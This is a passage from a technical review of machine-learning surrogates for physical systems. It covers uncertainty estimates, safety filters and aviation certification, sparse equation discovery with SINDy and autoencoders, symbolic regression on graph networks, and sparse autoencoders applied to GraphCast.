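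The researchers, at Ghent University and Boeing, trained networks without any maintenance flights, which begin with unusual oxygen levels. The networks' predictions disagreed strongly on those flights, so the disagreement worked as a warning. Adding networks stopped improving accuracy after the first few, but the error ranges needed about 23 networks before their coverage levelled off, and they were still sometimes too narrow. Disagreement would not reveal a mistake that every network had learned from the same data.

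An engineer can turn such estimates into a stated margin by widening them until they cover, say, 95 per cent of the cases in a held-back calibration set. The guarantee holds only on average over new cases from the same distribution, and an optimiser's choices do not come from that distribution. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) therefore adds a second rule that rejects any wing too far from its 20 nearest training designs. This keeps the search where the margin is more believable, but it also rules out any better wings further away.

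### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before the controller carries it out and changes it as little as possible to keep the system safe. The unstable system used earlier, $x_{k+1}=1.2\,x_k+u_k$, cannot recover from a state beyond 75 if the actuator's maximum output is 15. The filter therefore solves

$$\min_u\ (u-u_{\text{plan}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lvert1.2\,x+u\rvert\le75,\quad\lvert u\rvert\le15$$

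If the state is 70 and the controller plans an input of +10, the next state would be 94 and the system could not be recovered. The filter instead applies −9, which brings the state to 75, the highest state that full output can still hold. The controller can be a black box, but the filter cannot, because its guarantee depends on its own model. With the inaccurate surrogate $\hat x_{k+1}=x_k+0.8\,u_k$, the filter would allow an input of 6.25, and the real state would reach about 90. If an unknown push of up to 5 could also act on the system, the safe limit would fall from 75 to 50.

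Another method stores corrections for a network's known errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied it to software that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. A table already holds the correct advice for a fine grid of situations, but the full version takes up hundreds of gigabytes, too much for aircraft hardware. Using two simplified open-source versions of the system, the researchers trained a network to reproduce the tables, checked it at every grid point, and stored the right answer wherever the network was wrong. The network matched at least 97 per cent of the entries. Together, the network and its stored corrections were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and over ten times smaller for vertical ones.

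The result matches the table at every grid point, but the check does not cover situations between the points or show that the table itself is right. The method also requires someone to compute every answer in advance. With ten inputs of 100 values each, the table would have $10^{20}$ entries.

### Comparing one long prediction with two short ones

If a solver exists but is slow, a program can use the surrogate for easy cases and the solver for hard ones. It then needs to tell them apart without knowing the true answer. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, do this with a network that can predict any of several time spans in one step. For a state $s$ and a span $T$, they compare a single prediction with two successive predictions of half the length:

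$$\hat e(s,T)=\big\lVert f_\theta(s,T)-f_\theta\big(f_\theta(s,T/2),\,T/2\big)\big\rVert$$

In the real system, one full step and two successive half steps lead to the same state. If the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for either step length, and the true dynamics magnify a small difference by at most $L$ over a half step, the two predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon(2+L)$. For a fluid, this disagreement can be mapped across the grid. It was large along shocks and small in the smooth regions between them, even though the network was not given the shock locations.

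Lakshmanan and Chopra tested the method on chemical waves, supersonic flow with shocks, and a ball bouncing in a box. They scored how well the disagreement picked out the quarter of runs with the largest errors, again on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The median score over 54 combinations of system, time span and test set was 0.76. On ordinary test cases at the three longest spans, the method averaged 0.82, compared with 0.77 for three separately trained networks.

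Sending the quarter of runs with the most disagreement to the solver reduced the average error by 43 to 52 per cent. A random quarter would have reduced it by about 25 per cent, so roughly half of the benefit came from the map. The network alone was 26 to 72 times faster than the solver on the two fluid-like systems over the longest span, but the speedup fell to about threefold when the solver handled a quarter of the runs.

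The bound guarantees that a small error means a small disagreement, but a network with a small disagreement can still have a large error. A network that returns its input unchanged has no disagreement, and Lakshmanan and Chopra found that networks trained only to minimise disagreement learned to do this. A network that had consistently learned a gravity 5 per cent too weak would also pass, because two short falls under that gravity add up to one long fall under it. In tests with the ball's gravity and bounciness far beyond the training range, the score fell to 0.44 at one time span, which is worse than guessing. The errors there came mainly from miscounted collisions.

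The map requires no true answers, but setting the threshold for calling the solver requires held-out cases that resemble those in use. The fallback guarantees the solver's accuracy only for the runs sent to the solver. It is also unavailable for systems without a reliable simulator, such as the tokamak plasmas in Sonker and colleagues' work.

### Explaining a surrogate to the people who rely on it

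Someone who has to approve a design may want to know why the surrogate predicts it will perform well. Palar and colleagues recommend combining global and local explanations. A global explanation describes which inputs matter most over the whole range of designs, and experts can compare it with known physics. A local explanation shows what drove the prediction for a particular design, such as the proposed optimum or a likely failure. Engineers can use the two together to target new simulations at designs where the surrogate's predictions are doubtful.

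Palar and colleagues warn against treating an explanation of a surrogate as validation. The explanation describes the surrogate, so if the surrogate is inaccurate, a clear explanation can still be wrong about the real system. Even equally accurate surrogates can rely on different rules. If every heavy wing in the data is also thick, for example, one surrogate may predict the extra drag from weight and another from thickness. Both fit the data, but their predictions differ for a wing that is heavy and thin. Palar and colleagues list strongly correlated inputs and systems that change over time among the cases that current explanation methods handle poorly.

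*Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a larger role for explanations, which would be used in certification much as structural inspections are, to check whether a model's reasoning agrees with conservation laws and other known physics. This could reveal when a model tests well for the wrong reasons, but it would still require a separate check that the explanation is faithful to the network.

### What aviation regulators ask for

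According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the target for large passenger aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody could show this by testing alone, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) said applicants should define what their system is for and the conditions in which it may operate. They should also show that the training data are representative, test the system in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and watch for declining performance once it is in use. EASA added that people need a workable way to override the system, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

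EASA requires explanations to suit the safety and operating context, but does not require a full account of the mechanism. The evidence should also be proportionate to the risk. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This exemption fits a surrogate that only proposes wings for later simulation much better than one that flies the aircraft.

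Formal verification can supply some of the evidence by proving a property for every input in a region. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives two such properties for surrogates. The output should never fall, or never rise, as certain inputs increase, and small input changes should not push it outside set bounds. For example, a surrogate for braking distance should never predict a shorter distance for a heavier aircraft, other things being equal. These proofs cover untested cases, but they do not establish accuracy, because a network that predicted the same distance for every landing would satisfy both properties.

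Most of these requirements are not yet binding. EASA describes its 2024 concept paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, and lists the limits of human comprehension among the challenges. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a new draft of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. ED-324, the main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, was still a draft in late October 2026, with a target date of 31 December, according to *WG-114*, the page of the EUROCAE working group that is writing it. The group also plans a separate study, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

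## Building models from a few sparse latent variables

Knowing a system's mechanism helps most where data are missing, but many systems have mechanisms that are still unknown. Several research groups try to recover the mechanism from data by restricting a model to a few variables and terms, so that people can read the result. SINDy, the sparse method that Kaiser and colleagues tested as a surrogate for control, takes the variables as given and searches only for the terms.

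### Choosing terms from a list

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced SINDy for systems whose state $x$ obeys $dx/dt=f(x)$ with an unknown $f$. They assume that $f$ is a sum of a few terms from a long list of candidates. The user records the state at many moments and measures or calculates how fast it is changing at each. Let $X$ be the table of states, with a row for each moment and a column for each variable, and let $\dot X$ be the matching table of rates. SINDy then solves

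$$\dot X=\Theta(X)\,\Xi$$

Each column of $\Theta(X)$ contains the values of one candidate term, such as $x$, $xy$ or $x^3$, at each recorded time. Each column of $\Xi$ contains the coefficients of one variable's equation, and a coefficient of zero leaves its term out. Each equation is linear in its coefficients, so ordinary least squares can find them even when the candidate terms are highly nonlinear.

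Least squares on its own gives nearly every candidate a non-zero coefficient, because each extra term can absorb a little noise. SINDy therefore works in rounds:

1. It fits the coefficients of all the remaining terms by least squares.
2. It sets every coefficient smaller than a threshold $\lambda$ to zero.
3. It fits the surviving terms again, and repeats until no more coefficients fall below the threshold.

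Suppose that a quantity decays according to $dx/dt=-0.5x$, and that slightly inaccurate measurements at $x=1,2,3,4$ give rates of −0.46, −1.02, −1.54 and −1.98. With the candidates $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, least squares gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt}\approx0.17-0.66\,x+0.03\,x^2$$

A threshold of 0.2 removes the constant and squared terms, and the second fit gives $-0.501\,x$. The three-term formula matches the four measurements more closely, but at $x=10$ it predicts a rate of −3.4, while the true rate is −5.

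A higher threshold gives a shorter equation. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing several thresholds on held-back data and choosing the one beyond which removing more terms sharply raises the error.

Their best-known test uses Lorenz's three equations for convection:

$$\dot x=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \dot y=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \dot z=xy-\beta z$$

These equations have seven terms in total when multiplied out. The candidate list contained every product of $x$, $y$ and $z$ up to the fifth degree, giving 56 candidates for each equation and 168 coefficients in all. Using about 100,000 simulated states, with noise added to the rates of change, SINDy set 161 coefficients to zero and kept the correct seven.

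| Equation | Term | True coefficient | Recovered coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\dot x$ | $x$ | −10 | −9.9996 |
| $\dot x$ | $y$ | 10 | 9.9998 |
| $\dot y$ | $x$ | 28 | 27.9980 |
| $\dot y$ | $y$ | −1 | −0.9997 |
| $\dot y$ | $xz$ | −1 | −0.9999 |
| $\dot z$ | $z$ | −2.6667 | −2.6665 |
| $\dot z$ | $xy$ | 1 | 1.0000 |

The system is chaotic, so a forecast from the recovered equations still drifts away from the true path. But the forecast stays on the same attractor, the set of states the system settles into, so it reproduces the system's typical behaviour.

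### When the data or the list mislead

Brunton and colleagues also applied SINDy to simulated flow past a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100, where the cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides in a regular rhythm. The simulation tracked 292,500 values. They reduced these to three variables: the strengths $x$ and $y$ of the two dominant vortex patterns, and a shift $z$ in the mean flow. The accepted model in these variables is

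$$\dot x=\mu x-\omega y+Axz,\qquad \dot y=\omega x+\mu y+Ayz,\qquad \dot z=-\lambda(z-x^2-y^2)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a physical rate, not SINDy's threshold. SINDy found a similar model. Like the Navier–Stokes equations, it has no term that multiplies more than two variables together. But when Brunton and colleagues left out the data on how the flow approaches its regular rhythm, SINDy returned cubic terms instead. Once the rhythm is established, $z$ stays equal to $x^2+y^2$, so $Axz$ and $Ax(x^2+y^2)$ have the same value at every recorded moment and can be told apart only with data from a disturbed flow. Brunton and colleagues compare this to Kepler's ellipses, which describe where the planets go but not how they would respond to a push.

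They point out that experts needed about 30 years to explain how equations with only quadratic terms can produce the cubic behaviour of this wake. SINDy's achievement is smaller than that comparison suggests, because people had already supplied the hardest part of the answer, the variable $z$, in the 2003 work that settled the question.

Noise is a practical obstacle because SINDy needs rates of change. If two readings taken $\Delta t$ apart each have a random error of typical size $\varepsilon$, the calculated rate has an error of about $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon/\Delta t$. Errors of 0.001 in readings 0.001 seconds apart therefore give an error of 1.4 in the rate. Smoothing the data helps. In a test on a standard equation for the onset of oscillation, SINDy chose the right terms from noisy, smoothed data, but the cubic coefficients were nearly 8 per cent off. Another remedy avoids rates by integrating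 both sides:

$$x(t_2)-x(t_1)=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\Theta(x(t))\,\Xi\,dt$$

Random errors partly cancel in the integral. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) notes that researchers have used a version of the integral that averages over small regions to find fluid and plasma models.

SINDy can find the true equation only if the user has measured the right variables and the list of candidate terms can express the law, as *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) states. Suppose the list for a pendulum includes powers of the angle $\theta$ up to the third but no sine. The cubic that best fits $-\sin\theta$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ is about $-0.86\,\theta+0.093\,\theta^3$, with an error below 0.1 over most of that range. A pendulum that goes over the top and comes back to the bottom has turned through $2\pi$, where gravity gives it no sideways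 push, but the cubic predicts a push about 18 times the largest that gravity can exert.

A list of candidate terms can also be too long. Brunton and colleagues tested a system in which $x$ and $y$ oscillate while shrinking as $e^{-0.1t}$, and $z$ shrinks as $e^{-0.3t}$. SINDy recovered the system when the list stopped at the second or third degree, but the answer became ambiguous when it extended to the fourth or fifth. This is because $x^2+y^2$ shrinks as $e^{-0.2t}$ and its square as $e^{-0.4t}$, and a mixture of the two can closely approximate $z$. Brunton and colleagues suggest starting with a short list and extending it gradually.

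### Learning the variables and the equation together

Identifying the variables is the main unsolved problem in discovering equations, according to the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), which found that the vast majority of methods assume the variables are already known. A camera filming a pendulum records thousands of pixel brightnesses, and no short equation relates one pixel's brightness to its rate of change. A short equation does describe how the pendulum's angle changes, but the angle is not one of the recorded variables.

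Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, combined SINDy with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and restore it. The encoder $\varphi$ turns a measurement $x$ into a few latent variables $z=\varphi(x)$, and the decoder $\psi$ turns them back into an approximation of $x$. SINDy looks for a sparse equation $\dot z=\Theta(z)\,\Xi$. Training adjusts both networks and the coefficients together to reduce

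$$\lVert x-\psi(z)\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert\dot x-\nabla\psi(z)\,\Theta(z)\Xi\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert\nabla\varphi(x)\,\dot x-\Theta(z)\Xi\rVert^2+\lambda_3\lVert\Xi\rVert_1$$

The four terms have different jobs:

- The reconstruction term makes the latent variables retain enough information to restore the measurement.
- The term with $\lambda_1$ makes the equation predict how fast the measurements change. The decoder's gradient $\nabla\psi$ converts the latent rates into measured ones.
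- The term with $\lambda_2$ makes the equation predict how fast the latent variables change. The encoder's gradient $\nabla\varphi$ gives their actual rates.
- The term with $\lambda_3$ adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

The $\lambda_2$ term would be unreliable alone. An encoder could shrink $z$ a thousandfold, which would cut this error a millionfold, and the decoder could then enlarge $z$ again. The $\lambda_1$ term prevents this because it measures the error in the units of the data. Champion and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero for their Lorenz test.

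Every 500 passes through the training data, they permanently removed all coefficients below 0.1. They then trained for another 1,000 passes without the $\lambda_3$ penalty, which makes the surviving coefficients slightly too small. They ran each test ten times from different random initial weights.

| Simulated test | Measurements at each moment | Latent variables | Equations found in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
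| Lorenz variables and their cubes, mixed together | 128 | 3 | 2 with seven terms, 2 with ten, 6 with eleven or more |
| Spiral wave in a chemical reaction | 10,000 | 2 | 3 linear oscillations, 6 nonlinear ones, 1 with an extra term |
| Video of a pendulum | 2,601 | 1 | 5 correct, 1 linear oscillation, 4 with two terms |

In the Lorenz test, the better of the seven-term results was

$$\dot z_1=-10.0z_1-10.9z_2,\qquad \dot z_2=-0.9z_2+9.6z_1z_3,\qquad \dot z_3=-7.1-2.7z_3-3.1z_1z_2$$

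This does not look like Lorenz's system, since it has a constant and lacks a term. But shifting $z_3$ by a constant and rescaling the variables turns it into

$$\dot z_1=-10.0z_1+10.0z_2,\qquad \dot z_2=27.7z_1-0.9z_2-5.5z_1z_3,\qquad \dot z_3=-2.7z_3+5.5z_1z_2$$

The coefficients are close to Lorenz's 10, 28, 1 and 8/3, and the two 5.5s reflect only the choice of units. Champion and colleagues could make this conversion because they already knew the Lorenz equations.

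The ten-term equations predicted the rates better than the seven-term equation. The one that Champion and colleagues describe in detail left 0.006 per cent of the variation in the measured rates unexplained, compared with 0.02 per cent for the seven-term equation. Someone studying an unknown system and choosing by error alone would have picked an equation with three spurious terms. The models with 20 or more terms predicted the rates worst.

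In the spiral-wave test, linear and nonlinear equations fitted about equally well. All the data came from one simulation, in which the two latent variables repeatedly traced a single loop. Any equation that gives the right speeds on that loop will fit, and only data from loops of other sizes could have ruled some of these equations out.

On the pendulum, the five correct equations were also the five most accurate. The training swings went almost to the top, where the sine and a straight line differ greatly. The candidate list included a sine, so the method could select the right law without having to invent it.

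All three tests used almost noise-free data, which Champion and colleagues call a current limitation. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adapts the method to noisy measurements but still assumes that a few terms from a suitable list of candidate functions can express the dynamics.

### Many coordinates for the same data

An autoencoder's reconstruction error cannot determine its latent variables, just as a network's outputs cannot determine its hidden values. If the encoder returns $w=g(z)$ for some invertible function $g$, and the decoder undoes $g$ first, the output is the same. For a pendulum, the latent variable could be the angle, the angle's cube or something much stranger. What changes is the equation, which becomes $\dot w=\nabla g(z)\,\dot z$. Suppose that a positive quantity obeys $\dot z=-z$. With $w=z+z^2$, the same decay becomes

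$$\dot w=-2w+\frac{\sqrt{1+4w}-1}{2}$$

A list of polynomials contains no square root, so an equation in $w$ would need several terms to approximate what an equation in $z$ expresses with one. The penalty on $\Xi$ therefore favours $z$. But when $\dot z=-z$, the coordinate $w=z^2$ obeys $\dot w=-2w$, which is just as short and has twice the decay rate. Sparsity rules out most coordinates but does not always leave only one, so a coefficient in a learned equation need not be a physical constant.

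The list of candidate terms and the threshold also affect which coordinates the method tends to find. If all the latent variables become 100 times larger, the coefficient of a product such as $z_1z_2$ becomes 100 times smaller, and a threshold of 0.1 may delete a term that matters. In the pendulum test, the list included $\sin z$, which fixed the scale of $z$. If $z$ is $c$ times the angle, the law is $\ddot z=-c\sin(z/c)$, which is a multiple of $\sin z$ only when $c$ is 1 or −1.

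### How many variables a system needs

Champion and colleagues chose the number of latent variables before training. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, tried to determine this number from the network. Their network, SciNet, compresses observations into latent variables, and a decoder uses them to answer a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time. The latent variables therefore need to hold only the information required to answer the questions.

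For each latent variable, the encoder returns a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that range. The loss for a true answer $a$ and a predicted answer $\hat a$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2\big)$$

The sum is smallest when every $\mu_i$ is 0 and every $\sigma_i$ is 1, whatever the observation. A latent variable that keeps these values for every observation carries no information, so the network uses one only if it improves the answers enough to offset the increase in the sum.

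Iten and colleagues gave SciNet 50 positions from the first five seconds of a damped pendulum's motion and had it predict the pendulum's position at times up to ten seconds after the start. Of SciNet's three latent variables, one came to track the damping, another tracked the strength of the restoring force, and the third stayed almost constant. The typical prediction error was below 2 per cent of the starting amplitude.

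For the solar system, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth and had to predict them week by week. Its two latent variables became combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, the view Copernicus proposed. This result was largely due to the setup. Iten and colleagues simulated circular orbits and allowed each latent variable to change only by a fixed amount per week. On such orbits, angles seen from the Sun grow at a constant rate, whereas Mars as seen from the Earth sometimes moves backwards. Iten and colleagues acknowledge this kind of choice, writing that a good representation is not a property of the system but "a choice we have to make".

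They also proved that if the questions depend on $n$ independent quantities, a network with a smooth decoder needs at least $n$ latent variables. Without the smoothness requirement, one latent variable could store two quantities by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 became 0.1324.

SciNet's decoder remains a black box, so the method can yield meaningful variables without a readable law. *Joint Parameter Discovery and Generative Modeling of Dynamic Systems* (2021) also criticises SciNet for building in no physical constraints, which can make its predictions physically inconsistent.

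Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, estimated the number of variables from video, without prior knowledge of the physics. Their systems ranged from an elastic double pendulum to flames. A closely related method in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) has three steps:

1. An autoencoder compresses the images into 64 latent variables, many more than necessary.
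2. A statistical procedure estimates how many dimensions these variables really occupy, and rounds the result to a whole number $d$.
3. Another autoencoder compresses the 64 variables into $d$.

The estimate uses the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ of a point, which grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension being estimated. Doubling the distance therefore doubles the count along a curve, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by eight in a solid. A rigid double pendulum should give four, for two angles and two speeds. Nobody knows the right answer for flames, which makes the estimate more useful but also harder to check. The method produces candidate variables, but their meaning has to be worked out separately, and the freedom to change coordinates applies to them too.

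Encoding states with the right number of latent variables can still be difficult. One angle is enough to describe a point on a circle, but it jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, and a continuous encoder cannot reproduce that jump. The encoder must instead change very steeply near that point, which causes large errors. Floryan (2021), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, solves this by covering the states with several overlapping patches, each with its own coordinates, much as an atlas covers the globe with maps.

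### Forces in a graph network's messages

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) looked for laws inside a graph network, which passes messages between nodes as GraphCast does. Each node represented a particle. One small network $\phi_e$ computed a message $e$ for each pair of particles, and another, $\phi_v$, used the sum of the messages reaching a particle to predict its acceleration. This matches the structure of physics, where the forces on a body add up to determine its acceleration.

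Their argument for why messages should turn into forces is short. Leave out the masses, and suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. With one neighbour, $\phi_v(e_1)$ equals the force $f_1$. With two,

$$\phi_v(e_1+e_2)=f_1+f_2=\phi_v(e_1)+\phi_v(e_2)$$

A continuous function with this property must be linear. If a message has as many components as the force, $\phi_v$ is also invertible, so the message is the force after a fixed rotation or stretching of the axes. If the message has more components, they can mix the force with values that $\phi_v$ ignores.

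Cranmer and colleagues compared three kinds of network. The first had 100 message components, the second had 100 with a penalty on their size, and the third, a "bottleneck" network, had only two or three, matching the number of dimensions of space. They then checked how well the true force accounted for the most active message components.

| Simulated force | Network | Prediction error | $R^2$ between messages and force |
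|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, two dimensions | Ordinary | 0.047 | 0.03 |
| | With penalty | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| | Bottleneck | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| $1/r^2$ attraction, two dimensions | Ordinary | 1.6 | 0.00 |
| | With penalty | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| | Bottleneck | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| Electric charges, three dimensions | Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| | With penalty | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| | Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Making the messages sparse did not reduce accuracy in these tests. But prediction error did not indicate which networks had force-like messages. On the springs, three networks predicted almost equally well, although the main messages of one were unrelated to the force. On the charges, the most accurate network was one of those whose messages did not match the force.

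The next step was symbolic regression on a single message component. The search proposed formulas of increasing length, and Cranmer and colleagues chose the one that brought the largest proportional drop in error for the length it added. For $1/r^2$ attraction in three dimensions, they obtained

$$e_1\approx\frac{m_2\,(0.021\,\Delta x-0.077\,\Delta y)}{r^3}$$

This is an inverse-square law, because $\Delta x/r$ and $\Delta y/r$ only give the direction, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are mixed because the rotation is arbitrary. The search was tested on eight combinations of force and dimension. It recovered the law from all eight bottleneck networks, six of the eight networks trained with the penalty, and none of the ordinary networks. The bottleneck results depend on knowing the dimension of the force beforehand.

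Symbolic regression could not have done this alone. When Cranmer and colleagues gave the search the raw positions of six bodies, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly. The network makes the problem manageable by splitting it up. If two unknown functions each have a billion possible formulas, searching for both at once involves $10^{18}$ pairs, but searching for each separately involves only two billion formulas in total.

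*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) applied the approach to observed motion in the solar system. A graph network learned from 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and the large moons, and symbolic regression on its pairwise function gave a law equivalent to Newton's. The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues yielded no such law, but the graph network had far less to learn. It was built on the assumptions that bodies act on one another in pairs and that the effects add up, so it had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance.

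### What a short formula costs in accuracy

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. From a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, they trained a graph network to predict how dense the surroundings of each halo are, using the masses, positions and velocities of the halos nearby. With the penalty on messages, only one of the 100 components carried information. Symbolic regression gave

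$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density at halo $i$, $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos and the $C$s are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that the researchers had designed by hand.

Despite its different form, the new formula works much like the hand-made one, which added up the mass within 20 units of distance. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is about 20, so once the distance term dominates, doubling the distance reduces a neighbour's contribution about a millionfold. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the distance cutoff instead of fixing it. Cranmer and colleagues say the other differences between the formulas are less clear, and they left interpreting them to later work.

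To measure the formula's advantages and disadvantages, the researchers repeated the training without the densest fifth of the halos. The search produced a formula of the same form.

| Model | Error on the training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was 28 per cent less accurate than the network on the training halos and 37 per cent more accurate on the others. With its extra freedom, a network can fit details of the training data, and those details did not carry over to denser regions. Sparsity also reduced accuracy for the cylinder wake. When Brunton and colleagues relaxed the sparsity condition, the models matched the simulations almost perfectly but included higher-order terms that are not in the accepted explanation.

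Some recent work reports a gain in accuracy without the cost. Gao, Williams and Kutz (2025), in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators*, present SINDy-SHRED, which needs only a few sensors. A recurrent network turns the sensors' recent readings into latent variables, and a small decoder reconstructs the whole field from them. The loss is

$$\lVert X_t-\hat X_t\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert z_t-\hat z_t^{(i)}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Xi\rVert_0$$

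The first part is the reconstruction error. In the second, $\hat z_t^{(i)}$ is the latent state that the $i$th of several SINDy equations predicts from the previous latent state. The last part counts the non-zero coefficients. The equations range from very dense to very sparse, which lets the latent variables move gradually towards something a short equation can describe. Forcing them to follow a single equation from the start could discard information that the decoder needs.

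Gao and colleagues report that the resulting equations made more accurate long video predictions than four unrestricted networks (ConvLSTM, PredRNN, ResNet and SimVP), with less data, less training time and fewer parameters. The tests covered sea surface temperatures, simulated flows, and videos of a pendulum and a cylinder wake. These results are good evidence that a short equation helps when data are scarce, which Gao and colleagues emphasise. They are weaker evidence of how an unrestricted network would compare after training on a record as large as GraphCast's.

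Gao and colleagues also say they found a previously unknown physics model for every system they studied, including well-known ones. But a change of coordinates can make a familiar law look new, as in the Lorenz test. To establish that an unfamiliar equation in learned variables is a discovery about the system, someone would have to show that no change of variables turns it into the known law, or that it predicts something the known law does not.

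### Turbulence and systems without a short law

Three variables were enough for the cylinder wake because the flow at a Reynolds number of 100 settles into one repeating pattern. A turbulent flow has independent eddies of many sizes. By a classical estimate, the number of grid points needed to resolve them grows as $Re^{9/4}$, which gives a billion at a Reynolds number of 10,000. The proof by Iten and colleagues implies that a smooth decoder with a few latent variables cannot reproduce all of the eddies' independent motion. Gao and colleagues also test on simulated turbulence, but a model with so few variables can at best follow the large patterns.

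The list of candidate terms quickly becomes unmanageable as variables are added. With 100 latent variables and products of up to three of them, each equation has 176,851 candidate terms. A model that leaves out the small eddies also has to approximate their effect on the large ones, the same difficulty that limits Reynolds-averaged models.

Other systems have few variables but no short law in any obvious list of candidates. For example, a smooth polynomial could not closely imitate the abrupt switching of Zolman and colleagues' drag controller. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple rule for how the latent variables change, and they suggest trying increasingly complex rules until the predictions are good enough.

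If no short equation fits, the variables may be wrong, the list of candidate terms may be incomplete, the data may be too noisy, or the true law may be long. The poor fit alone is not enough to tell which. A user can test some of these explanations by adding terms or collecting cleaner data, but failing with a finite list of terms cannot prove that no short law exists. For large surrogates such as Walrus, researchers have therefore tried training the network without this restriction and then fitting a sparse dictionary to its internal activity.

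## Reading sparse features out of trained surrogates

Researchers usually look for sparse structure inside a trained surrogate with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the surrogate's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. AI researchers first used SAEs widely on language models. Since 2025, several groups have applied them to weather networks, flow surrogates and PINNs.

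### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units are the obvious place to look for physical patterns, but one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A layer can represent more patterns than it has units if each pattern has its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, and if few patterns occur at once. Suppose that two units represent three weather patterns by the directions

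$$d_1=(1,\ 0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only the second pattern is present, with strength 2, the units have values −1 and 1.73. The first unit would also be at −1 if the third pattern were present instead at the same strength, so its value alone is not enough to tell the two apart. Measuring the activity along each of the three directions gives −1, 2 and −1. Keeping only the largest value recovers both the pattern and its strength.

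An SAE learns such directions from data. If $v$ is the list of a layer's values at one place and time, the SAE computes

$$\alpha=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha+b$$

The items in the dictionary are called features, and the encoding matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each one a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoding matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the SAE adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's score. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $b$ to bring $\hat v$ as close as possible to $v$. Every direction has length one, so the score $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present. Some SAEs replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the scores, much like the penalty on coefficients in Champion and colleagues' autoencoder.

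A larger $k$ gives a more accurate reconstruction but leaves more active features to interpret at each place. Some features may also never activate. To reduce the number of unused features, designers often add a loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

MacMillan and Ouellette compare SAEs with SINDy, whose user writes the list of candidate terms and gets a readable equation. An SAE learns its own features, and someone must then work out what each one means. An SAE also describes a layer's contents at one moment, not how they will change. Its advantage is that the surrogate keeps its full accuracy, because its weights stay the same. But the surrogate's training did not encourage it to develop readable variables.

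### Cyclones and sea ice inside GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on the activity in GraphCast's processor after the eighth of its 16 rounds. Running the network on 40 years of weather gave them 2.39 billion lists of 512 values, one list for each mesh node at each time. Their main SAE represented each list using 32 of its 4,096 features.

To look for a tropical cyclone feature, they used a data set in which people had outlined storms on weather maps. They trained a simple classifier on each feature separately and scored it by

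$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

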